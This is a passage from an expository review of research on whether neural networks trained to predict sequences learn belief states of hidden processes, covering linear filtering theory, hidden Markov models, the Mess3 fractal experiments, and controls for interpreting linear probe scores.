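The matrix R turns past data into an estimate. The blocks that multiply past outputs are K, (A − KC)K, (A − KC)²K and so on. The blocks that multiply past inputs are the same, with B in place of the final K. Sattar and colleagues call R the extended controllability matrix. In the temperature example, R is the row (½, ¼, ⅛, …). The last term in the equation is what remains of the estimate from L steps ago, and it shrinks quickly as L grows.

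The best forecast of the next H outputs is Ox̂(t), where O is the observability matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAᴴ⁻¹. With enough history, this forecast is close to ORz(t). The past affects the forecast only through the n numbers in the state estimate, so the ideal predictor has the same structure as the network, with R in place of G₁ and O in place of G₂.

Gradient descent still has to find the solution, and the loss is not convex. For example, suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, g₁ and g₂, and the loss is lowest when g₂g₁ = 1. Every pair with that product, such as (1, 1) or (2, ½), is equally good, but at (0, 0) the gradient is zero and the loss is high. Sattar and colleagues prove that, with enough data, every local minimum is a global one, and at every other point with zero gradient the loss curves downwards in some direction. Gradient descent with small random perturbations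 can escape from such points. But the usual convergence guarantee does not cover training with a limit on the weights, and Sattar and colleagues leave that case open.

Training fixes only the product G₂G₁, which approaches OR as the record gets longer. Suppose that the two are equal. If O has rank n, there is a matrix O⁺ with O⁺O = I, and so

R = O⁺OR = O⁺G₂G₁ = SG₁,  where S = O⁺G₂

Multiplying the hidden numbers G₁z(t) by S therefore gives Rz(t), which is nearly the Kalman estimate. When the hidden layer has exactly n numbers, S is invertible because R has rank n. S is then a similarity transform, a change of coordinates that leaves the system's inputs and outputs unchanged.

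For a record of T steps, Theorem 4 of Sattar and colleagues gives a bound on the squared difference between x̂(t) and SG₁z(t) that shrinks as 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the difference itself therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as much data. The bound is weaker when some direction of the state barely affects the outputs.

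The theorem has four main conditions, and each rules out a different kind of failure.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The system is observable | With only a velocity sensor, the car's position never affects the outputs, so the network has no reason to estimate it. |
| The network predicts far enough ahead (H ≥ n is enough) | With a position sensor and H = 1, the hidden layer needs only the next position. It need not keep velocity as a separate quantity. |
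| The network sees enough history (L ≥ n, and more if the filter forgets slowly) | If the filter keeps 99% of its old estimate at each step, ten readings leave out 90% of the estimate from before the window. |
| The hidden layer has width n | A narrower layer cannot hold the full estimate. |

A wider hidden layer is less of a problem for a probe. If G₂G₁ still equals OR, then R = SG₁, where S is a linear readout from h numbers to n. Predicting further ahead than necessary increases the error bound, because distant outputs are noisier.

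The experiments agree with the theorem, though they don't test all of its conditions. On random systems with a four-dimensional state, the average training loss was lowest at width 4 (0.618), but it was nearly as low at width 7 (0.621), a difference well within the variation between runs. With the correct width, a linear map from the hidden layer matched the Kalman estimates with a mean R² of 0.999 for H = 1 and 0.998 for H = 5. On simulations of an underwater vehicle and an aircraft, the mean R² was at least 0.979.

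The 0.999 score is surprising because those random systems had only three outputs. With H = 1, O has three rows, so its rank cannot be 4 and the theorem does not apply. The test design may explain the score. Sattar and colleagues fed the same slowly growing sine wave into every input, and they fitted and scored the linear map on the same trajectory. A linear system driven by one sine wave tends to settle into motion with only two independent directions, so a hidden layer that lacked part of the state could still score well. A stricter test would vary the inputs and score the map on a trajectory not used to fit it. Comparing the result with random first-layer weights would show how much of the score depends on training.

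### What a probe adds

More data cannot determine the transform S, because a system with matrices SAS⁻¹, SB and CS⁻¹, and its noise transformed to match, has exactly the same input-output behavior as the original. For the car, one network might store position and velocity while another stores their sum and difference, and both would make the same predictions.

The limit on the weights removes some of this freedom. In the temperature example with H = 1, the network can multiply the estimate by any nonzero number s in the first layer and divide by s in the second. Weight decay favours making the overall size of the weights equal in the two layers, which happens when s is about 1.32 or −1.32. So weight decay fixes the scale but not the sign. When the state has several dimensions, any rotation of the hidden numbers is still possible.

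A linear probe trained on labels can supply the rest. Sattar and colleagues trained such a probe when they fitted S to the Kalman estimates. Labels of the true state would also work, given enough varied examples, because the Kalman estimate is the average of the true state given the past, and regression on noisy labels recovers that average. Here a probe trained on the true state does find the network's own estimate, because that estimate is already the ideal one.

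Without labels, a researcher can recover only the properties of the state that are the same in all coordinate systems. These include the number of dimensions and how quickly the components decay or oscillate, because changing coordinates turns A into SAS⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. They don't include which direction represents velocity. Clustering a model's activations, or finding the directions in which they vary most, has the same limitation.

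### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries a hidden vector from one step to the next and updates it with each observation, as a filter does. Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, give conditions under which such a vector contains the state of a nonlinear system. They treat the network as a continuous process:

dz/dt = κg(z, o)

where z is the hidden vector, o is the observation and κ sets the network's speed.

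The central condition is contraction, which means that when two copies of the network start from different hidden vectors but receive the same observations, the distance between their hidden vectors must shrink at least as fast as e^(−κt). The hidden vector then depends less and less on its starting value and follows a function of the physical state, z ≈ T(x). For T to give different states different hidden vectors, the observations and their first ℓ time derivatives must determine the state. The hidden vector also needs at least p(ℓ+1) numbers, where p is the number of sensors, and the network must satisfy a rank condition that nearly all linear systems meet. For the car with a position sensor, p and ℓ are both 1, so two hidden numbers are enough.

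If two states x produce the same hidden vector z, no decoder can tell them apart. If the network contracts too slowly, its estimate may still depend on its arbitrary starting point. Increasing κ speeds up contraction, but the theoretical upper bound on the effect of sensor noise grows as κ^ℓ, and so does the sensitivity of the decoder that maps z back to x. In a simulated oscillator, errors fell until κ reached about 2 and then rose.

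This theorem, unlike the linear one, allows T to be nonlinear. A linear probe might therefore fail to recover the state from a hidden vector that determines it exactly, while a more flexible probe succeeds.

The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist. Andrieu and colleagues offer some evidence about training from a standard recurrent network that corrected a robot's estimated position, using data from 27 km of driving. Nothing in the network's design enforced contraction, but it still learned to forget its starting point in 20 trials. However, it was trained on position labels from a laser-based system, so the experiment doesn't show what training for prediction alone would have produced.

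### Looking back instead of remembering

There is a general argument that recurrent networks must keep a state estimate. If such a network drops a fact it will need in ten steps, it cannot get the fact back. So, as Shai and colleagues explain, a recurrent network that predicts every next token as well as possible must hold all the past information that matters for the entire future.

A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so its final-layer activations don't have to contain everything it will need later. Suppose each sequence starts with a random A or B, continues with 50 coin flips, and ends by repeating the first letter. During the coin flips, the first letter has no effect on the next token. The transformer can leave it out of the final-layer activations there, then use attention to retrieve it at the end. Its predictions are optimal throughout, but a probe on the final layer halfway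 through the sequence may not recover the first letter.

A belief state here means any summary that is enough to predict the whole future. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some sequences, a network can predict the next token correctly even though the vector entering its output layer is not a belief state. The same holds for networks that predict a fixed number of future tokens at once. The theorems don't establish how often trained transformers behave this way.

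*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training task to next-token prediction. A small extra network is trained to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token. If both tasks are performed perfectly, the final-layer vector must be a belief state. In the example, the vector just before the last letter has to contain the first letter, because the output layer needs it to predict the last one. The vector one step earlier must also contain it, since the extra network's only inputs are that vector and a coin flip. The same argument applies to each earlier vector, back to the start. The guarantee does not extend to ordinary next-token training, which lacks the second task.

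### Hidden states with identical futures

For text, a hidden Markov model is a closer analogy than a moving car. Let b be the row of probabilities that an ideal observer gives to the hidden states before the next symbol. In the notation of X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, E(i, v) is the probability that state i emits symbol v, and T(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j. The chance that the next symbol is v is the sum of b(i)E(i, v) over all states, so the forecast for the next symbol is

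bE

After that symbol the state moves, and without seeing the symbol the observer's probabilities become bT. The forecast for one symbol later is therefore bTE, and for k symbols later it is

bTᵏE

In the keyboard example, after one playful message and a possible handover, b is (0.74, 0.26). The next message is playful with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.64, and the one after that with probability 0.62.

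These forecasts are linear in b, just as the car's future readings are linear in its state, so the matrices E, TE, T²E, … together serve as the observability matrix. Sometimes E alone is enough to determine b. In this example, P(child) = (P(playful) − 0.2)/0.6, so the forecast for the next message determines the belief. If two hidden states emit symbols with the same probabilities, the next symbol cannot distinguish them. But as *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (2008) notes, two consecutive symbols may distinguish them if the states have different transition probabilities.

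Separate forecasts for each future position can fail to distinguish two different sources. Suppose one source sends either only As or only Bs, with equal probability, and another flips a fair coin for each letter. Before any letter arrives, the forecast for both sources is ½ at every position. After a single A, however, the first source is certain to continue with As. Prediction therefore depends on the probability of each possible continuation as a whole.

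*Computational Mechanics* defines two histories as belonging to the same "causal state" if and only if they give the same probabilities for all possible futures. Grouping histories by their probabilities for the next symbol alone gives a coarse partition, and considering longer futures splits the groups until no more histories can be separated. A researcher's hidden states may be finer than causal states. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) points out that a process can always be described equivalently with more hidden states.

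Suppose two children share the keyboard with the parent, and both write playful messages 80% of the time. The parent always hands over to the younger child, who later passes the keyboard to the older one. Each child gives it back to the parent with probability 0.1 per message. Knowing which child is typing doesn't improve prediction, because future messages have the same probabilities either way.

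The messages do contain evidence about which child is typing, though. Suppose the younger child passes the keyboard to the older one with probability 0.3 per message, and the parent is certainly typing at the start. If the next four messages are all playful, the probability that the typist is the older child, given that it is one of the children, rises from 0 after the first message to 27%, 49% and 65%. An ideal observer asked about the older child would use this evidence. Training a network only to predict messages doesn't reward using it, because the network could reach the lowest possible loss with a single number for the probability that either child is typing.

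A probe for the older child might still score above chance, because the activations retain the length of the run and that length correlates with the answer. Such a score would not show that the network distinguishes the children. Training also doesn't force the network to discard the difference, because the loss is the same whether it keeps the two cases apart or merges them.

Other training tasks can change which cases merge. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues that training a model to predict a token several steps ahead can make hidden vectors more similar when they lead to the same token by different routes. The model may then treat a route as possible when it isn't.

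### How far the theorems are from a language model

The strongest of these results, by Sattar and colleagues, covers a linear network, Gaussian noise and a state with a known number of dimensions. A language model has many nonlinear layers, and nobody knows what the state of the process behind human writing is or whether it has a manageable size.

The output layer is another difference. In the linear network, the forecast is linear in both the hidden layer and the state, so one is a linear function of the other. A language model's last layer is linear in log-probabilities:

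ln(P(y)/P(y′)) = f · (g(y) − g(y′))

where f is the final activation and g(y) is the vector for token y. If two models give the same probabilities, and the differences between their token vectors span the whole space, their final activations must be linear functions of each other. This is the counterpart of the similarity transform, and *All or None* (2024) extends the analysis to models with activations of different sizes. But the forecast bE is linear in the belief, and its logarithm is not.

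In the keyboard example, the log-ratio of the two forecasts is ln((0.2 + 0.6p)/(0.8 − 0.6p)), where p is P(child). This is nearly linear in p: the tangent at p = 0.5 reaches 1.20 at p = 1, where the true value is 1.39. So when single symbols give only weak evidence, a linear probe for the belief can work well even if the network stores only the log-ratio. The curve bends more when a single symbol can give almost conclusive evidence.

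*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) uses the linearity of forecasts to justify linear probes, but it has to assume that the transformer stores the belief.

The theorems also describe networks whose loss is at or very near the lowest possible value. In the keyboard example, using the belief of 0.74 instead of a default of 0.5 lowers the expected loss on the next message by 0.04 nats, the unit of loss based on natural logarithms. X stopped training when a model came within 0.02 nats per token of the optimum. A model could meet that threshold while ignoring any hidden variable that would improve its predictions by less than 0.02 nats per token on average. A user's age or mood may change only a few words in a long conversation, so tracking it could improve predictions by much less than that.

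## Experiments where the hidden process is known

When researchers build the process that generates the training data, a linear probe usually recovers the ideal belief state well from the trained network. They dispute how much of that success comes from what the network learned and how much from information already in the input.

### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues began this line of work in 2024 with a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states and three letters, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

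| Letters seen | P(state A) | P(state B) | P(state C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Seeing an A maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, pulled towards corner A. Each of the other letters does the same with its own corner. Each new letter shrinks the copies again, so the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

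Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations on only the letter sequences from this process. They then fitted a linear regression from the transformer's final-layer activations to the ideal beliefs, and the regression's output reproduced the fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to fit any figure. A control experiment tested this by shuffling which belief belonged to which sequence, and the regression then put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal also took shape gradually during training, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved.

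Mess3 has a limitation as a test, because the forecast for the next letter already determines the belief:

P(next letter is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × P(state A)

Any network that predicts the next letter well must therefore have this information in its final layer. That alone does not guarantee a linear fit, because the output layer works with log-probabilities, while the belief is linear in the probabilities themselves. But experiments on Mess3 cannot test whether a network keeps information it will need only later.

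In the second process, different beliefs can lead to the same forecast of the next bit. The process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Nothing marks where each group of three begins, so an observer has to infer that too and can reach 36 different belief states. Suppose the observer knows where the group began and has seen only its first bit. The second bit is random whether the first was 0 or 1, so the forecast is the same in both cases, but the beliefs differ because the first bit helps determine the third.

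Shai and colleagues could recover the beliefs for this process only by joining the activations of all the layers. They attribute this to the final layer needing only the next-token forecast. In the joined activations, the distances between recovered beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), while the distances between next-token forecasts matched them much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept more information than its next prediction required. How much more is uncertain, because the regression may have overfit. Joining four layers gives it 256 inputs, and only 2,046 different sequences of one to ten bits exist. The held-out test they report is for Mess3, not this process.

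### Five processes at once

Ordinary text reflects many hidden variables at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes in parallel: three versions of Mess3, with three symbols each, and two processes with four symbols each. They gave every combination of one symbol from each process its own token, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The network received only token numbers, with nothing to indicate that each stood for five symbols.

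A joint belief about all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or ten in total, and lose no information if the processes are independent. Training reduced the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations from about 100 to 11. These activations had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

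Regression recovered all five beliefs. To test whether the beliefs occupied separate directions, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues varied the symbols of one process while keeping the other four fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activations moved. The five sets of directions spanned a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they barely overlapped. This is a favourable case for the linear readout condition, because a probe for one belief picks up little interference from the others.

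Another experiment replaced some of the tokens at random, which made it a poor choice to keep five separate beliefs, one for each process. An observer who can't tell whether a token is genuine should link the beliefs, because a token that fits badly with one process is more likely to be noise and should count for less as evidence about the others. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, the representations later expanded again and the networks predicted better. A network's own estimate can therefore differ systematically from the ideal one, because the network treats linked variables as unrelated.

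In all five processes, as in Mess3, the next-symbol forecast determines the belief, so these results don't show whether the network represents longer-range information. The number of dimensions also doesn't prove that the network tracks beliefs, because the trained token embeddings, which reflect only the current token, already occupied about 12 dimensions.

### What a probe can get from an untrained network

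*Markovian Circuit Tracing* tests how much training contributes. The hidden process has four states and six symbols. The easy, medium and hard conditions use the same probabilities of moving between states but differ in how much the states' symbols overlap. One state, for example, sends its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy condition, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one. The paper trains five small two-layer transformers in each condition, 15 in all, and fits linear probes for the ideal belief.

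X then fitted the same kind of probe to an untrained transformer with the same design and to a plain record of the last four symbols. The errors below are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another and are zero when the two are identical.

| Belief probe | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², trained network | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
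| Error, trained network | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Error, untrained network | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Error, last four symbols | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |

The R² of 0.925 is weak evidence that the network has learned to track the hidden state, because the untrained network does about as well and the four-symbol record does better in every condition.

One reason may be that the belief is often close to a weighted sum of recent symbols. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports that recurrent networks with no nonlinearity before the output layer predict sequences from hidden Markov models almost as well as the ideal observer. An untrained transformer already mixes the vectors of earlier symbols into each activation, and the probe can learn suitable weights.

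X also tested whether the activations reflect how the hidden state changes over time. It sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another. The table gives the KL divergence of those counts from the true transition probabilities.

| Source of the clusters | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
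| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Trained network, labels shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The four-symbol record does badly on this test, which is therefore harder to pass with surface information alone. The trained network clearly beats the untrained one only in the medium condition. In the easy condition the difference is well within the variation between runs, and in the hard condition the trained network does no better than random states.

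To test whether the clusters affect the output, X replaced an activation with a donor activation from another sequence. If they do, a donor from a different cluster should change the prediction more than one from the same cluster. The difference between the two effects, again measured as KL divergence, was 0.227 in the easy condition, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one. X made the swap at "resid_post_1", which usually means the output of the second layer, the last in these networks. If it does here, the new activation passes straight to the output, so the test shows that different clusters produce different next-symbol forecasts, but not that any later computation uses the hidden state.

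The hard condition is less informative than it looks, because there was almost nothing to learn beyond how common each symbol is. The published probabilities imply that knowing the true state would improve the prediction of each symbol by only about 0.019 nats over knowing these frequencies. The networks finished training an average of 0.0190 nats short of the optimum, so by that measure they had learned little or nothing beyond the frequencies. A linear probe still recovered the ideal belief from them with an R² of 0.777.

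### When the posterior is decodable but not represented

A posterior is the probability distribution over a hidden variable given the evidence, so a belief state is one example. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) argue in *When sufficiency is insufficient* that decoding a posterior from a network is never enough on its own to show that the network computed it. In their example, a "copycat" network passes its inputs unchanged to its hidden layer, and a flexible decoder can do all the inference itself.

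They therefore propose a second requirement, which they call the functional information bottleneck. A decoder must be able to recover the posterior from a hidden layer, but not the inputs. Inference discards information, since many different inputs lead to the same conclusion, so a layer that still contains all the details of the inputs may only have rearranged them.

They tested networks that other researchers had said represented probabilities. Some combined two noisy signals about the same quantity, and others added two quantities together. These networks performed well but kept nearly as much information about their inputs as the copycat did. Recurrent networks with only 13 hidden units learned to track a drifting quantity over 40 steps, the task the Kalman filter solves. They discarded some information about older readings, but less than the ideal filter would, and the posterior was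 harder to decode from them than from a copycat that stored a short window of recent readings. Cutting the hidden layer to five units didn't produce a compact posterior either.

These networks were trained on squared error, which rewards a good point estimate but not a representation of the uncertainty around it. A next-token predictor must output a probability distribution, so its training gives it more incentive to keep the posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel did not test transformers, and the strict requirement probably does not suit them. Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem implies that a transformer's activations retain the entire prompt in principle, so a sufficiently powerful input decoder would disqualify every transformer, whatever it had learned.

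Kalburge and Lengyel also describe a weaker standard, which lets a layer keep other information as long as a linear readout can isolate the posterior. This standard suits a residual stream better, and the probes of Shai and colleagues test something close to it. But in the task with two signals about one quantity, the copycat also meets this standard, because the logarithm of the posterior is a linear function of the inputs. So a linear probe's score should be compared with the score of the same probe applied to the inputs, as in X's four-symbol control.

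### Does the 2024 result survive?

X describes the belief-probe results as reproducing, in a simpler setting, the accessibility that Shai and colleagues found. The results suggest that a recovered belief state, even one with a fractal shape, is weak evidence of learning. Shai and colleagues did not compare their probe with a linear map from the last few letters.

They could reply that their regression error fell during training for both processes, so training added something the probe could use. They could also point out that they trained for far longer, a million epochs on freshly generated sequences, while X's networks saw 1,200 sequences for at most 30 epochs. Their strongest case is the process with the two random bits. Its third bit is uncorrelated with either of the other two alone, so no weighted sum of recent bits can predict it. A linear probe on a four-symbol record should therefore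 do badly, but an untrained transformer might not, because it is nonlinear.

Later work also examined how the network computes its estimate. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues report that the first attention layer performs a restricted form of Bayesian updating, combining evidence from earlier tokens in parallel instead of one token at a time. They report that this produces intermediate fractals that are related to the ideal one but differ from it. The research organisation Simplex (2025) writes that the theory correctly predicted the embeddings, attention patterns and activations in the original Mess3 network. Such predictions are harder to explain away than a probe score, because an untrained network would not be expected to match them.

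Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They changed the same network's activations so that the probe read out a chosen belief, then checked whether the next-letter probabilities changed as that belief implies. They compared ordinary regression, which Shai and colleagues had used, with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. As a reference, they used a method that searches directly for the directions with the right effect on the output.

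| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search for effective directions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression reads the belief best and has virtually no effect on the network when used for steering. To see why, split the activations into uncorrelated directions. The weight that the probe gives each direction is

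weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary regression has λ = 0. If the activations barely vary along some direction, the denominator is tiny, and even a slight covariance with the belief earns a huge weight. In the Mess3 network, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ took 92% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Testing on held-out sequences didn't reveal the problem, since the ordinary probe still had the lower reading error there.

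The Mess3 network has a plane of activations that acts like a belief, and steering within it works almost as the theory predicts, but the fractal in this plane is visibly distorted. The finest detail in the 2024 picture apparently came from directions with little influence on the output, which makes the network's estimate look more exact than it is. Emneby and colleagues also intervened at the very end of the network, and in Mess3 the belief and the next-letter forecast carry the same information, so their result can't distinguish a network that uses a belief state from one that has simply computed its next prediction. Running the same test at an earlier layer on the two-random-bits process could distinguish them.

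### A hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking text

All of these processes generate strings of meaningless symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) keeps the ideal estimate but uses text closer to English. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Jerpelea picked eight unrelated directions from such a dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B and, as the model wrote, added one of them to its activations at every token, which slightly shifted its choice of words.

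The hidden variable is which of eight directions, arranged in a ring, is active. At each token, the active direction stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours, so it changes about once every 20 tokens. An ideal observer who knows these transition probabilities, and can compute the model's word probabilities under each direction, can apply Bayes' rule at each token. This observer identifies the active direction correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

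Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on about 102 million tokens of this text, without access to the first model or the hidden states. At the best layer, a linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the true state 57.7% of the time. Each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state, so a network can detect a variable that affects each word only slightly if it is trained on enough text.

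A control network trained on text with the same eight directions and the same average stay, but the variable jumped to any other state with equal probability instead of moving around the ring. On the ring text, a probe on this network still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. Most of the score therefore comes from recognizing the eight styles of wording, which requires no knowledge of the ring. A probe on a third network, trained on text with no added directions, had a low R² but still identified the state more often than chance.

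Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to the main network having learned how the states follow one another. A further test supports this: the two networks scored the same on the part of each document before the first change of state, where information about the ring doesn't help. The comparison may understate the difference, because the probe is trained on beliefs that already incorporate the ring and can partly apply the ring's structure to traces of the previous state in the control's activations. But there was only one network of each kind, and another training run might change either score.

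The arrangement of the eight states gives clearer evidence. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state and found that the averages lay on a circle in ring order. This could be an artefact, because activations just after a change still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the circle disappeared from the two main directions of variation, but a search across all planes still found one, which accounted for 38% of the variance between the averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight states around a ring, the true order fitted best. For both controls, it ranked near the middle. Jerpelea did no interventions, so it is unknown whether the network uses this arrangement.

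### Pretrained language models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave ordinary language models sequences from hidden Markov models that the language models had not been trained on. The language models had to infer both the rules of the process and its current state from the sequence. Across 12 language models and 75 processes, predictions generally approached the ideal observer's as the sequences grew longer.

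Dai and colleagues probed one of the models, Qwen-3-1.7B, using only the directions in which its activations vary most, which avoids the problem Emneby and colleagues identified. With enough of those directions, the probe could read the ideal belief almost perfectly from the second layer onwards. But when the process changed slowly and its symbols were noisy, replacing the whole activation in the first three layers with one from another sequence did not change the prediction to match, although the same replacement worked in later layers. This is probably because later layers gather the evidence again from earlier positions, which the replacement leaves unchanged.

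The researchers also tested whether a quantity simpler than the ideal belief drives the models' predictions. The best candidate was a forecast based on a weighted combination of the last four symbols, with the weights fitted to the sequence so far. Transferring this quantity from one sequence to another changed the output more than transferring the corresponding quantities from the other methods they tried. They conclude that the models approximate the ideal observer using only a short window of recent symbols, even where a longer memory would predict better. If they are right, a probe for the ideal belief succeeds here because the models' own, cruder estimate is close to it.

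Another model, OLMo-2-1B, predicted these sequences less well. A probe still recovered the ideal belief from its activations with a high R², but replacing the whole activation never moved the model's predictions towards those implied by the new belief.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies a user's preferences in a flight-booking task, where an ideal Bayesian assistant's beliefs about the user are known exactly. In fine-tuned models, linear probes could recover this assistant's beliefs from before and after the last of five rounds, starting at layers 15 to 25. Here too, X's question is whether a simple record of the user's earlier choices would give a probe the same score.

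Nobody can list the hidden states behind natural text in advance, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to discover them by searching Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. The method sorts the 16,384 directions of a sparse autoencoder into groups that span similar subspaces, then checks whether each group's activity fills a shape with three or more corners. On a small transformer trained on five artificial processes, the method found all five, with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89.

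However, such shapes can arise without any belief. For example, one direction might be active in instructions, another in advertisements and a third in lists of file data. Together they form a triangle with one type of text at each corner, even though the model may never hold an estimate that mixes them. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. If the triangle reflects a real belief state, position within it should predict the next token better than any single direction does, and Levinson uses this as the main test.

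Five of 13 candidate groups in Gemma passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples. Levinson also assembled random groups of directions. Three of these had passed the initial screening for shape, and Levinson reports that none of the three passed this test. (According to the caption to the results, one did, but the figures below it show none.) Three random groups are too few for a comparison, because if five passes fell at random among all 16 groups, all three random groups would fail 29% of the time.

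Steering did not separate the real groups from the random ones either. Levinson pushed the model towards a chosen corner of the triangle and had a second model judge whether the text changed accordingly. The best real group scored 0.419, but one random group scored 0.358, higher than every other real group that qualified for the test. The best group seems to track grammatical person, with one corner each for first-, second- and third-person text. The judge could not reliably recognise the second-person corner even in unsteered text. For samples in the middle of the triangle, where a mixed belief should matter most, a single direction predicted the next token better than position in the triangle did.

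## What a probe score shows, and what it does not

When researchers build the hidden process themselves, they can compare a probe's output with the ideal estimate. With natural text, they usually have only the probe's score. A high score can mislead them because the probe may have learned to do the task itself, the input may already have contained the answer, or the model may never use the information the probe decodes. Each problem has a classic control, and researchers can use a newer method to assess how much a score could have revealed at all.

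### When the probe learns the task

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task from any activations that still identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters for ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Their control task instead assigns each word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

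| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe predicted the real tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

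Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports another problem. Accuracy on the random tags is supposed to depend only on the probe, but it dropped substantially when the control task was run on a model with random weights. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the activations make each word easy to identify, and not that the probe is too powerful.

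The control also needs something that recurs between training and test data, as words do. Every conversation in a set of user data is different, so if a researcher assigned each one a random user age, no probe could beat chance on new conversations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position as the recurring feature. Its probes predict success from hidden states, and success is more common at some positions than others, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. The paper shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link with the question. All 50 of its main probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another.

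Some probes have little to fit, such as the common kind whose direction is the difference between the average activations of two classes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tests such directions on a different dataset from the one that produced them, so the probe's capacity matters less. It compares them with directions from shuffled labels and with random directions. The scores of these two controls differ more in spread than in average, so a probe that beats the average random score may still be within the range of chance.

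### When the input gives the answer away

Even a simple, selective probe can succeed just because the answer is obvious from the input. One check is to train the same kind of probe on a baseline, such as the vectors for individual words before the model has combined them, and subtract the baseline's score from the original probe's score.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues show in *Conditional probing* (2021) how this subtraction can fail. Suppose an activation records whether an ambiguous word such as "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, but doesn't record the part of speech of words that can only have one. Ambiguous words are a minority, so a probe on the activation does worse than a probe on the word vector. The subtraction then gives a negative number, even though the activation contains exactly the information that the context adds.

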